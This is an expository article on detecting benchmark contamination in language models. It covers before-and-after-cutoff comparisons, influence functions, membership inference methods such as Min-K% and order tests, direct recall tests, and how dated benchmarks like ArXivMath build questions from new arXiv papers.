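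Earlier researchers had found that models did clearly worse on the newer problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite the 400 problems in its first release, which date from May 2023 to March 2024. The rewrites changed names, settings and test values but kept the method of solution. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array with a given sum became one about two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on newer problems in the original versions but no clear drop in the rewritten ones.

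This is evidence that the newer problems weren't simply harder, since the rewritten versions should have kept that difference. But the study charts the monthly scores without estimating the change, and o4-mini might have made some problems easier by stating them more clearly.

The group also tried multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini lost 7.6 points on events after its cutoff with the original wording and 5.0 points with new wording, so most of the drop remained. GPT-4 lost only 1.0 point with the original wording and gained 2.8 with the new. No model can have learned about later events in training, so these figures help in judging the test itself. GPT-4 must have answered many of the questions from common sense or by eliminating options. If a real lack of knowledge lowers a model's score by only one point, a flat result on theorems is poor evidence that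 the model recalled nothing.

Rewording doesn't always remove the benefit of exposure. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 leaked GSM8K problems, repeating the training four times for each model. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on unseen paraphrases, relative to problems that were not leaked. About 76% of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, with an interval from 50% to 113%. Rewording removed the whole benefit in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, but those models could hardly solve competition problems.

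An evaluator who compared the original questions with paraphrases would therefore have detected only about 6 of the 25 points. But the paraphrases kept the numbers and the answer, and the leaked problems came late in training and in the form of the test. A theorem in the middle of a paper has neither the late placement nor the test format. The *CleanScore* result shows that a model can use what it has learned about a problem when the wording changes, but not how often it does so with theorems.

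### Tracing an answer to its paper

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model used a particular paper, so Zhang, Dev and colleagues also used influence functions. Ruis and colleagues used the same method to estimate how much each training document had contributed to an answer.

The test needs a model with public training data, so the group used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They chose 40 arXiv papers that were certainly in its data and wrote one cloze and one transformed question for each. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence on each answer.

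| | Cloze questions | Transformed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| Source paper in the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

Forty papers is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. According to the study, the difference shows clear recall on the cloze questions, while the transformed questions are much harder to connect with their source.

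Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of question share different amounts of text with the paper. A cloze question is most of an abstract, so the paper contains nearly the same words in the same order. Training on that text would make the missing words more probable. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which influence scores largely followed surface features of the text. It also cites a study in which a standard word-matching formula from search engines was better than an influence method at finding documents that contained a given fact.

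They also tested influence functions directly by training small models with and without the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checking whether the method found those texts. The texts with the highest scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. The method also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models, and the usual corrections change what it estimates.

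The researchers could settle much of this by adding 40 papers from after OLMo 2's cutoff to the 10,000 documents and asking cloze questions about them. This control is possible because the method works on any text, including papers the model has never seen. If the new papers also ranked first about three-quarters of the time, the ranking would mostly reflect shared wording. If they ranked much lower, the case for recall would be far stronger.

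The low figure for transformed questions is also ambiguous. Ruis and colleagues found that answers to reasoning questions draw on many documents that show how to do a calculation, and seldom on one that contains the answer. If OLMo 2 worked out its answers this way, the source paper would rank low because the model didn't rely on it, rather than because the new wording had hidden it. The scores also don't depend on whether the model would have answered correctly, so a paper can rank first for a question the model gets wrong.

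Still, 17.5% is well above chance. Matching each transformed question to one of the 40 papers at random would give one correct match on average, and there were seven. The rewritten questions therefore keep some connection to their sources, even if it is only a shared topic or an unusual term.

### Was the test able to find a drop?

The interval around the average gain of 2.19 points treats the results as 16 independent observations, one for each model in each subject. But all eight models answered the same questions, so the interval understates the uncertainty. If the questions from early 2025 happened to be easy, every model with an earlier cutoff benefited. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, count repeated answers to one question as a single observation for a similar reason.

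The margin of error is larger still for a single model. The study used a cutoff of October 2023 for o3-mini, which leaves only six months of earlier papers, or about 200 mathematics questions. This makes the margin of error on o3-mini's change in accuracy about 8 points. At the 40% accuracy in the earlier example, recall would have to supply about 13% of all answers to cause a drop that large.

Shihab and colleagues give a rule for how many questions an audit needs:

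m ≈ (2.49 / αe)²

Here α is the share of questions that the model has seen, and e is the average difference between seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. The 2.49 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the example with 5% recall, α is 1, the difference is 3 points and e is about 0.06. The test then needs about 1,650 questions if we know the model's accuracy on unseen papers exactly, and about 3,300 from each side of the cutoff if we have to measure it. *Test of Time* had 856 mathematics questions in all. For a current model that would get 90% right without recall, the same 5% would add only half a point, and the test would need more than 40,000 questions from each side.

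The rule is an approximation, and in the experiments by Shihab and colleagues it was unreliable when the sample size it gave was small. But no reasonable correction would make 856 questions enough to detect a drop of 3 points.

Neither a larger sample nor equal numbers of questions per month would correct for changes in difficulty. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growth of arXiv may have brought in more trivial papers, which would make newer questions easier. If this raised scores on newer questions by 3 points, it would cancel out a 3-point advantage from recall on older ones.

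A drop in accuracy after the cutoff can also be mistaken for a sign of contamination. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, asked five leading models to forecast events whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. None of the models could have memorized an outcome, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier events than on the later ones. A model's knowledge is more current shortly after its cutoff than a year later, so its accuracy can decline without any contamination.

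Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores from one model can't measure the inflation without a further assumption. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of the questions on older papers. Its accuracy without recall could be anything from 0% to 40%, whatever it scores on newer papers, because the older and newer questions may not be equally hard for it. Adding more questions would make the 40% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

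Other evaluators have drawn different conclusions from similar data. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources after their cutoffs, and concluded that contamination was unlikely, but it had only three such questions for GPT-5.4. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 did 1.6 points better on the earlier period, with an interval from −5.3 to +8.5. It rightly does not treat even that interval as a limit on the effect of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

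### When does the training data really end?

The test also relies on the cutoff date. The first version of the arXiv study took its dates from an unofficial list on GitHub, and even official dates can be misleading. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B about dated events and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes such gaps partly to the many older copies of pages in large web collections and partly to imperfect removal of duplicates.

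An error like this makes recall harder to detect. The study put o4-mini's cutoff at June 2024, so the older group of papers covers 14 months. If the model's knowledge of new papers actually stopped ten months earlier, it could recall papers from only 4 of those 14 months, and the expected drop would shrink from 3 points to less than 1.

Nobody has shown that the tested models were trained on these papers. The LaTeX collection that many open developers reuse ends in April 2023, and the study's first papers date from May 2023. The developers of the eight models may have collected newer papers themselves, or included them as PDFs and web pages, but their training data is not public. Papers published just before a model's cutoff have also had little time to be copied elsewhere, so even those in the data may have had only a weak effect on the model.

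### Two models, one set of papers

Comparing two models can show how much the difficulty of the questions changed. Suppose model B has a later cutoff than model A, and both answer questions about two groups of papers. One group appeared between the cutoffs, so only B could have been trained on it, and the other appeared after both.

| Papers | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B could have seen | 30% | 41% | 11 points |
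| Neither could have seen | 28% | 34% | 6 points |

B scores 7 points lower on the newer papers than on the older ones. A also scores 2 points lower on them, although it saw neither group, so the newer questions seem to be about 2 points harder. That leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of exposure, whereas the simple before-and-after test would give an estimate of 7. The same 5 points separate B's lead over A on the older papers, which only B could have seen (11 points), from its lead on the newer papers, which neither model has seen (6 points).

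Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that without exposure, B's lead would have been the same on both groups, though the models don't have to be equally good. Zhang and Stadie point out that a weak comparison model can break this assumption. If A scored 3% on everything, its score could hardly fall on harder questions, so the calculation would attribute all 7 points to exposure.

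It is therefore safest to compare models of similar ability. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to estimate contamination by grouping 69 models according to whether their cutoffs came before or after a benchmark's release. The models that couldn't have trained on the benchmark were mostly old and weak. For GSM8K, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions. The estimate became stable only when they chose a benchmark with models of similar ability in both groups.

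An evaluator can also check the assumption on papers that neither model could have seen. Suppose B's lead on those papers shrinks by 0.2 points with each month of publication date, and the two groups in the table are ten months apart on average. We would then expect B to lead by 8 points on the older group even without exposure, and the estimate would fall from 5 points to 3.

Even a correct estimate would include more than the effect of the source papers. B has also learned from other mathematics written between the two cutoffs, such as papers that use similar methods or settle a related question. If B solves a problem with a technique from one of those papers, it is deriving a new result with a known method, which most of us wouldn't call contamination. The 5 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of the source papers, provided the other assumptions hold.

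*Test of Time* suits this comparison because it tests two versions from each model family and lists different cutoffs for them. The comparison would need the monthly results, because the published averages divide the papers at a different date for each model. The two Gemini models have listed cutoffs in August 2024 and January 2025, so each group of papers would cover five months and about 165 mathematics questions. If the two models' answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would be about 10 points, twice the effect in the example.

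A study would need roughly 1,400 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. The closest existing source, MathArena's dated editions, had produced 387 final-answer questions by October 2026. *RealMath* got 280 questions from 4,000 papers. At that rate, building two new groups would take about 40,000 papers, roughly as many as arXiv now receives in a month across all subjects.

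## How can one tell whether a model recalls a given paper?

An evaluator can compare scores before and after a training cutoff to learn about large groups of papers, but the comparison can't settle whether a model's answer about braided grids came from the 2022 paper. For that, the evaluator has to test the model on that paper. The choice of test depends on whether the evaluator has access to the training data, the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, or only its written answers. Most of these tests try to establish that a text was in the training data, but a model can train on a theorem and still be unable to recall it.

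### Searching the training data

If the developer has published the training data, the evaluator can search it for the paper. The simplest method is to search for an exact string. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025) used this method to build MathCONTA, a set of 100 problems for testing contamination detectors. Fifty of the problems occur word for word, with full solutions, in OpenWebMath, an open collection of mathematical web pages. An exact search did not find the other fifty. Some pages in the collection had the question but not the solution, because the original website hid the solution in a section that readers had to expand. A match on a question therefore doesn't show that the training data also contained the solution.

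An n-gram search is more tolerant. It counts how many of a text's n-word runs occur anywhere in the corpus. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) uses seven-word runs to search the Pile, an open corpus whose arXiv papers date from before July 2020.

Such a search easily misses matches in mathematical writing. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "every braided grid with `$n$` rows has at most `$3n-2$` crossings". If we count each formula as a word, the sentence has eleven words and five seven-word runs. Another author writes the same sentence but types the first formula as `\(n\)`, which looks identical in print. All five runs contain that formula, the fifth word, so the search finds no overlap. Stripping out the formatting first would fix this case, but the search would still miss a paper that uses m for the number of rows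 or says that the crossings "never exceed" the bound.

The search can also find matches for papers that are not in the corpus. In arXiv texts outside the Pile's training portion, an average of 39% of the seven-word runs occurred somewhere in that portion. Mathematicians use many stock phrases, so a few shared runs are weak evidence that a paper was in the corpus, but a long match is close to proof. For a theorem about an unusual object, it may work better to search for the object's name, such as "braided grid", and read the results, since the name is likely to stay the same when the wording and notation change.

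### Perplexity and Min-K% Prob

If the developer has released only the model's weights, the evaluator can still compute the probability that the model assigns to each token of the paper. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities in one number, the exponential of the average loss per token. Low perplexity can result from training on the paper or from predictable writing. Evaluators therefore compare it with a baseline, such as a second model's loss on the same text, the text's compressed size, or the model's loss on slightly altered copies.

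*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, introduced a method called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising tokens, while a familiar one contains fewer. If E is the set of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is their average log-probability:

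score = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E

A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data. Suppose that "at most 3n − 2" consists of five tokens, and that two models assign them these probabilities:

| | at | most | 3n | − | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that has not seen the paper | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model that has seen the paper | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

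With k = 40, only the two least likely tokens count, "3n" and "2" for both models. The scores are −3.11 for the first model and −1.15 for the second. The perplexities, 4.2 and 1.9, differ less because they also include the three easy tokens.

In practice, the evaluator has only one of these rows and must decide whether −1.15 is high. The score might be high because bounds of this form are common. A 2024 paper, *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, notes that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words. For example, "let n be a positive integer" contains no low-probability tokens for any model.

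Rewording causes the opposite error, making a test miss text that was in the training data. Duan and colleagues took arXiv texts that were in the training data and replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning. The loss test flagged only 2.5% of these edited texts at a threshold where it flagged 10% of unseen texts. The model evidently gave the substitutes lower probabilities than the words of a text it had never seen. Min-K% is also weaker on reworded text. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), its average score on 32-token passages falls from 62.3 for the originals to 58.1 for paraphrases.

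### Little better than chance

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a text was in its training data. Researchers usually measure its success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Duan and colleagues tested five methods, including Min-K%, on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They took 1,000 arXiv texts from the Pile's training portion and 1,000 from its held-out portion. For models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.56. The texts came from all fields of arXiv, and each had at most 200 words, so a test on whole papers might do somewhat better.

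The researchers suggest two reasons for the poor results. The models were trained on a huge corpus for only about one pass, so a single text may have left little trace. Seen and unseen texts also overlap so much that the distinction between them is unclear. When the researchers kept only unseen arXiv texts that shared at most 20% of their runs of words with the training data, the AUC for the largest model rose to between 0.72 and 0.79, but this comparison leaves out most normal papers.

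Earlier studies had reported much better results, often on a benchmark called WikiMIA, which uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as seen texts and pages about events from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. A detector can separate these groups by date without detecting whether a text was in the training data. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) shows this by comparing the newer pages with older Wikipedia text that the model had also not seen. Min-K% still separated the two.

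Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and tried to identify training texts without using the model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words caught 95% of the seen texts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 43% for the best published method. On a set of arXiv papers, they guessed that a paper was in the training data if its citation labels contained no year from 2022 or later. This rule caught 10.6% of the seen papers without a false alarm. The best published method, which used the model, caught 5.9% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

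Choosing papers from neighbouring months reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the seen papers came from February 2023 and the unseen ones from March, the best published method caught 2.5% of the seen papers at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a short list of telltale words caught 2.7%. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a word from one conference's submission template. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts in all six datasets they examined. Such differences also make post-cutoff decay hard to interpret.

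### Stronger attacks

These methods may have been too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried an attack that requires far more computation. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a web corpus. For each text, they could then estimate the loss of a model that had trained on it and of one that hadn't, and compare the target model's loss with both. The random split also prevents systematic differences in date between the texts a model trained on and those it didn't.

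The attack clearly beat chance, but under normal training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7, ranging from 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters to only 0.553 for the largest one. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Papers that a developer repeats in the training mix, as Ai2 did with its arXiv text for Olmo 3, may therefore be easier to detect than these experiments suggest. But nobody outside a large company could afford to train hundreds of copies of a current model to find out.

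Researchers keep proposing less demanding detectors, and WikiMIA, the older benchmark, is still in use. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses it alongside a benchmark by Duan and colleagues. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), which presents a method that needs only a model's outputs, acknowledges in its footnotes that members and non-members may be separable by date in two of its test sets. A high AUC on WikiMIA alone does not justify trusting a detector on theorems.

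### Mathematical problems

MathCONTA tests detectors on mathematics with contamination that arose naturally in pretraining. Its 100 problems are word problems, contest problems and questions from an internet forum. Mathis tuned six kinds of detector on 70 of the problems and tested each on the other 30, using four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all trained on OpenWebMath.

Min-K% did best, with 56% of its verdicts correct, against 50% for guessing. The 95% interval is 48% to 64% if the 120 verdicts are treated as independent. But they cover only 30 problems, so if the models' results on a problem tend to agree, the margin could be as large as 18 points either way. The results don't rule out a modest signal, but they make it unlikely that any of these detectors is reliable enough to judge a single problem.

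Mathis wrote some of the clean problems and translated others from German textbooks that were never online, so they may read a little differently from the contaminated ones. Such a difference could have made detection easier, but the detectors still did no better.

### The order test

For whole benchmarks, there is a test with a sounder statistical basis. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, cite a 2023 study by Oren and colleagues, which found that a model's memory for the order of its training samples is strong evidence of a leak. Suppose someone uploaded a benchmark as a file of 500 questions, and their order is arbitrary. A model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. The evaluator computes the probability of the whole file in its original order and then in m random orders. If b of the shuffled files are at least as probable as the original, then

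p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

With 99 shuffles, p = 0.01 if the original ranks above all of them. This false-alarm rate is exact, and it doesn't depend on a comparison group, so differences in date or difficulty between groups can't distort it.

The test fails if the order of the questions isn't arbitrary. When questions get harder as the file goes on, or later ones refer back to earlier ones, even a model that never saw the file may assign a higher probability to the original order. The test also misses a leak if the developer shuffled the questions before training. It is of little use for a research paper, because a proof reads better after the lemmas it uses, whether or not the model has seen the paper. A positive result for a benchmark built from arXiv papers would show that the benchmark had leaked, but not whether the model had seen the source papers.

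### Detecting reworded questions

Liang and colleagues propose a method for finding questions that appeared in the training data in reworded form. The method also needs token probabilities. The model answers a question 50 times at a temperature above 0. For each answer, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens and divides the sum by the answer's length. The score is the variance of these 50 numbers.

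The reasoning is that a model which has seen a similar question will follow the remembered solution in some answers and wander off in others. The numbers then fall into two groups, with means μ₁ and μ₂. If a share π of the answers follows the remembered solution, this adds to the variance

π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

In the formula, the added variance is largest when half the answers come from memory and falls to zero when all of them do, so this method could miss a perfectly memorized solution. An older method called CDD instead treats nearly identical answers as evidence of memorization. Each method could work for a different degree of memorization, but an evaluator doesn't know the degree in advance.

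Liang and colleagues tested DVD by fine-tuning models on reworded problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. DVD's AUC was between 0.67 and 0.77. Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-K%, scored between 0.61 and 0.69 and won only one of the eight comparisons. CDD performed at chance level.

However, DVD's results depend on how many unlikely tokens it counts. For one model, the AUC ranged from about 0.58 to 0.75 as this number varied between 5 and 35, and Min-K%++ scored 0.69 on the same data. The models had also trained on the reworded problems just before the test, in some cases ten times. A restatement of a theorem that occurs once in the middle of pretraining would be much harder to detect.

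### Completing a text

With a closed model, the evaluator usually sees only written answers. The evaluator can give a model the first part of a text and compare its continuation with the original, as in the experiments where Qwen2.5 completed contest problems. For a paper, the prompt might be the first half of the abstract or a theorem statement cut off after "has at most".

A match between a model's output and a paper is stronger evidence of recall when the model is less likely to have guessed it. If a model that hasn't seen the paper would guess each token correctly 30% of the time, it would get 3 tokens in a row right about once in 37 attempts and 15 in a row about once in 70 million. A correct "3n − 2" is therefore weak evidence by itself, but a long, oddly worded sentence is strong evidence.

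A failed completion is weak evidence that a model doesn't recall a paper, because the model may have learned a theorem without memorizing its wording. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, measured the effect of rewording. They gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of the text of problems from MATH and had it write 16 continuations of each. At least one continuation reached the right answer for 38.6% of the original problems but only 19.1% of the reworded ones.

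The evaluator can also check whether the model prefers an original text to altered versions of it, a 2025 method by Golchin and Surdeanu that Liang and colleagues mention. With one original and three paraphrases, a model that guesses will be right 25% of the time. A higher score may not come from memory, because if another model wrote the paraphrases, the original may be the only one that reads like a mathematician's writing. Running the same test on abstracts from after the training cutoff would show how often the model can pick the original on style alone.

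### Cutting off the reasoning

Memorization is hard to detect when a model can reason. Lan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math solved 95.8% of GSM8K training problems it had seen and 96.2% of versions with new numbers, so there was no sign of memorization.

One test for recall prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. With an open model, the researchers begin its reply with words that introduce the final answer, so that the answer has to come next. With a closed model, they instruct it to give only the answer. They compare its performance on each question with its performance on a counterpart that needs the same steps but has different wording and different numbers of similar size. A model that has memorized answers should do better on the originals, whereas one that can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning should do equally well on both.

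To test this on known contamination, they used training questions that the developers of two models had listed in their technical reports. They then reworded these questions, which reverses the usual situation, where the training data contains the reworded version and the test has the original. As a control, they used GSM1K, a set of school word problems published after both models' cutoffs. The table shows accuracy without reasoning:

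| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math on MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math on MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math on GSM1K | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math on GSM1K | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math scored 18 points higher on the originals than on the versions with new numbers, and about two-thirds of this advantage remained after the rewording. On the problems neither model had seen, the difference was small and had opposite signs for the two models.

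As with other altered problems, one could object that the new versions are simply harder, at least when the model has to answer at once. Human raters judged 94 of 100 MATH pairs equally difficult, but they may have been thinking of full solutions. A second experiment is better evidence against this objection. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on six reworded versions of half of Omni-MATH. Without reasoning, the model then got 26.7% of 1,000 questions from that half right in their original wording, and 16.7% with new numbers. The test found almost no evidence of contamination for the other half of the benchmark.

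The study turns each difference into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1, based on its p-value:

B = 1/(−e · p · ln p), confidence = B/(B + 1)

This applies when p is below about 0.37. B is the strongest support that such a p-value can give for contamination, so the second formula gives an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming a 50% chance to begin with. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71. With a starting chance of 30%, it would give at most 0.51.

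On MATH-500, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original problems and 32.9% on versions with new numbers, which gave a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, which gave a confidence of 0.55. Lan and colleagues say they don't know why the results differ, and they make no claim about GPT-5.1's training data. They also warn that instructions to skip the reasoning may work less well on future closed models.

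The comparison with new numbers can easily miss contamination when the questions come from research papers. A model that remembers "at most 3n − 2" can answer for 41 rows as easily as for 40 by substituting the number, so it would do well on both versions. To detect this, the evaluator would need a comparison question based on a different theorem, preferably from a paper that the model can't have seen, and would have to show that the two theorems are equally hard to guess.

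### What a positive result is worth

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the papers it flags. Suppose a model has seen 300 of 1,000 papers, and a detector flags 40% of those, or 120. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 35 of the 700 unseen papers, so 120 of the 155 flagged papers (77%) were seen. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, it flags 140 unseen papers, and only 46% of the flagged papers were seen.

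Detectors meant to tell whether a model was trained on a paper can mistake unseen older papers for seen ones. Duan and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of arXiv papers from after the Pile's cutoff as seen. The same thresholds wrongly flagged between 10% and 24% of unseen papers from the same period as the training data, because the detectors were partly responding to how recent a paper was.

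A detection rate of 40% is also optimistic. In the comparison of February and March papers, the best method detected only 2.5% of the papers in the training data at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 30% of all the papers tested were in the training data, about 52% of the papers it flagged would actually have been in it.

### Older arXiv papers

For an arXiv paper from 2022, 30% is far too low a starting estimate. Developers have collected these papers in bulk for years, so suppose a model has seen 950 of 1,000 such papers. The detector with the 20% false-alarm rate flags 380 of them and 10 of the unseen ones, so 97% of its positives are correct. But an evaluator who assumed that the model had seen every paper would be right 95% of the time. The detector does not flag the other 610 papers, but the model has seen 570 of them, so an evaluator who trusted a negative result would be wrong 93% of the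 time.

It is therefore more useful to presume that an older paper was in the training data and ask whether the model can recall its result. Inclusion in the training data is a poor guide to recall. In the MathCONTA study, the four models made 160 attempts at problems from the AIME contest and the forum and gave only one correct answer, although half of these problems were in their training data with a full solution. Across all the problems in the study, the models solved 28% of the contaminated ones and 20% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hayes and colleagues likewise found no correlation between how easily their attack could identify a text as training data and how easily they could extract it from the model.

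An evaluator can test recall directly by asking for something the model can't work out. For example, a question might ask how many crossings a braided grid with n rows can have, without defining a braided grid or letting the model reason before it answers. A correct answer then comes from memory or a lucky guess. Similar questions about papers published after the model's training cutoff show how often it guesses right. If it guesses 10% of such details correctly and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing at least four out of five right for the braided-grid paper is about 1 in 2,000. Even if the model remembers the details, it may have learned them from lecture notes instead of the paper.

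A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since one failure doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 recalled more rare facts when the prompt included a few worked examples. A model might also recall the bound only after writing out the definition and drawing a two-row grid, which it can't do with its reasoning cut off. The evaluator should therefore try several prompts before concluding that the model doesn't know the result.

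## How can a test be built from papers without leaking the answers?

It is hard to tell whether a model recalls a given paper, so many evaluators use papers that are too new to be in its training data. A dated benchmark is a test that its makers rebuild at intervals from such papers. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues first used newly held contests, because popular tests such as AIME 2024 are widely available online. Models soon scored highly on the new contests too, with GPT-5.5 reaching 97% on the 2026 AIME. MathArena has since replaced its contests with questions from recent arXiv papers.

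### How ArXivMath makes a question

ArXivMath is the MathArena test that asks for final answers. Suppose earlier authors conjectured that large braided grids on a cylinder have at most 3 crossings per row, and a paper posted in July 2026 proves that the limit is 10/3. This paper would go through four stages under the method that Dekoninck and colleagues introduced in August 2026.

GPT-6 Astra first reads only the title and abstract, and rejects about 95% of papers. It must accept any paper that disproves a conjecture, as this one does, and reject papers that mainly prove a value others had already conjectured. ArXivMath marks only the answer, so a model could get credit for such a value by repeating the conjecture.

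Refuted conjectures have another advantage, because a model that relies on the older literature will answer 3 and be wrong. Something similar happened when the MathArena team gave GPT-6.1 Sol true and false versions of 53 statements from BrokenArXiv. The model reached the wrong verdict in 4 of 212 responses, all of which were about the same result and relied on a 1996 theorem that the source paper had just refuted.

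In the second stage, the model reads the paper's full LaTeX source and writes one question, with its answer and the passages that support it. The question has to define braided grids on a cylinder and state every condition, because the models taking the test won't see the paper. It must not contain 10/3 or make that value easy to infer. Earlier editions used questions written from abstracts, which often leave out technical conditions.

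In a separate call, the model then receives the question and the supporting passages, but not the proposed answer. It works out the answer and checks that the question can stand alone, has exactly one answer, doesn't reveal that answer, and depends on a new result. A question that fails any check is rejected. This catches questions that misstate the paper, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake in the paper, because the passages contain the result. The novelty check is similarly weak because it relies on the authors' own account of earlier work. If they overlooked a 2019 paper that already had 10/3, the check will probably miss it too.

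Finally, a person reviews each surviving question and corrects or drops it. An edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of review. The August edition had 57 questions, 25 of which asked for a quantity that an earlier paper had described as unknown.

The models that take the test can use Python and the algebra program SageMath on a local machine, but not the internet. Another language model compares their answers with the reference answers. Under the instructions, a model that can't solve a problem should make its best guess, and a correct guess gets full credit.

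A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model could have proved the theorem. A question from the December 2025 edition asked what fraction of a certain kind of directed graph one may have to delete to remove all its cycles. About 90% of attempts gave 2/5, which comes from a simple example with five vertices. The right answer is 3/7, which comes from a less obvious example with seven. The models that found this example got full credit, though none of them proved that deleting 3/7 is always enough.

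### Is three months short enough?

MathArena drops each edition from its current ranking after three months. The questions are public, and every copy that other people make is another way for the questions and answers to enter a training corpus. EvalScope, a separate collection of tests, already includes 103 questions from early editions.

A three-month limit is sensible but not completely safe. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out at least two months after its June cutoff. A model with a cutoff at the end of August and the same gap could come out at the end of October. It might have trained on the August questions, which would still count towards the ranking.

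Dekoninck and colleagues report that models score almost always very consistently on editions from before and after the models' release, and take this as a sign that the protocol limits contamination. The consistency is good evidence against one kind of leak, the memorization of answers from older editions. If a model that would otherwise score 40% had memorized half of an older edition's answers, it would score 70% on that edition, and the drop on the next one would be obvious.

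Smaller leaks could easily go unnoticed. For a model that scores around 65%, the difference between two editions of about 50 questions has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. Even if the model recalled half the answers in one edition, its gain would still be within that margin. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% in August, 91.5% in September and 90.4% in October. A model that scores around 90% could gain only 10 points by memorizing a whole edition, which is less than the margin of error of about 12 points.

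The comparison also uses release dates, which come later than training cutoffs. Papers from July 2026 appeared before Fable 5.1's release but after its cutoff, so we would expect similar scores on July and September papers whether or not it had memorized thousands of older papers. A more informative comparison would also test each new model on editions from well before its cutoff. MathArena has editions going back to December 2025, although those from before the change of method in August are easier.

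Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 64.9% in August to 45.7% in October, while the scores of four other leading models changed by less than 7 points. A leak of the August questions would produce this pattern, but so could chance. The margin of error on the drop is between 16 and 19 points, depending on how closely repeated attempts at a question agree. The drop was also the largest of five changes, and with five models there is a greater chance that at least one score changes this much by luck. Tests on more editions would help to show whether a leak or chance caused the drop.

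### The correlation with FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a private benchmark whose problems come from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between 28 models' scores on Tier 4 and on ArXivMath. They argue from this that using a language model to write questions, and drawing on papers that may involve AI, does not seriously bias the results. The correlation does suggest that both tests measure much the same ability.

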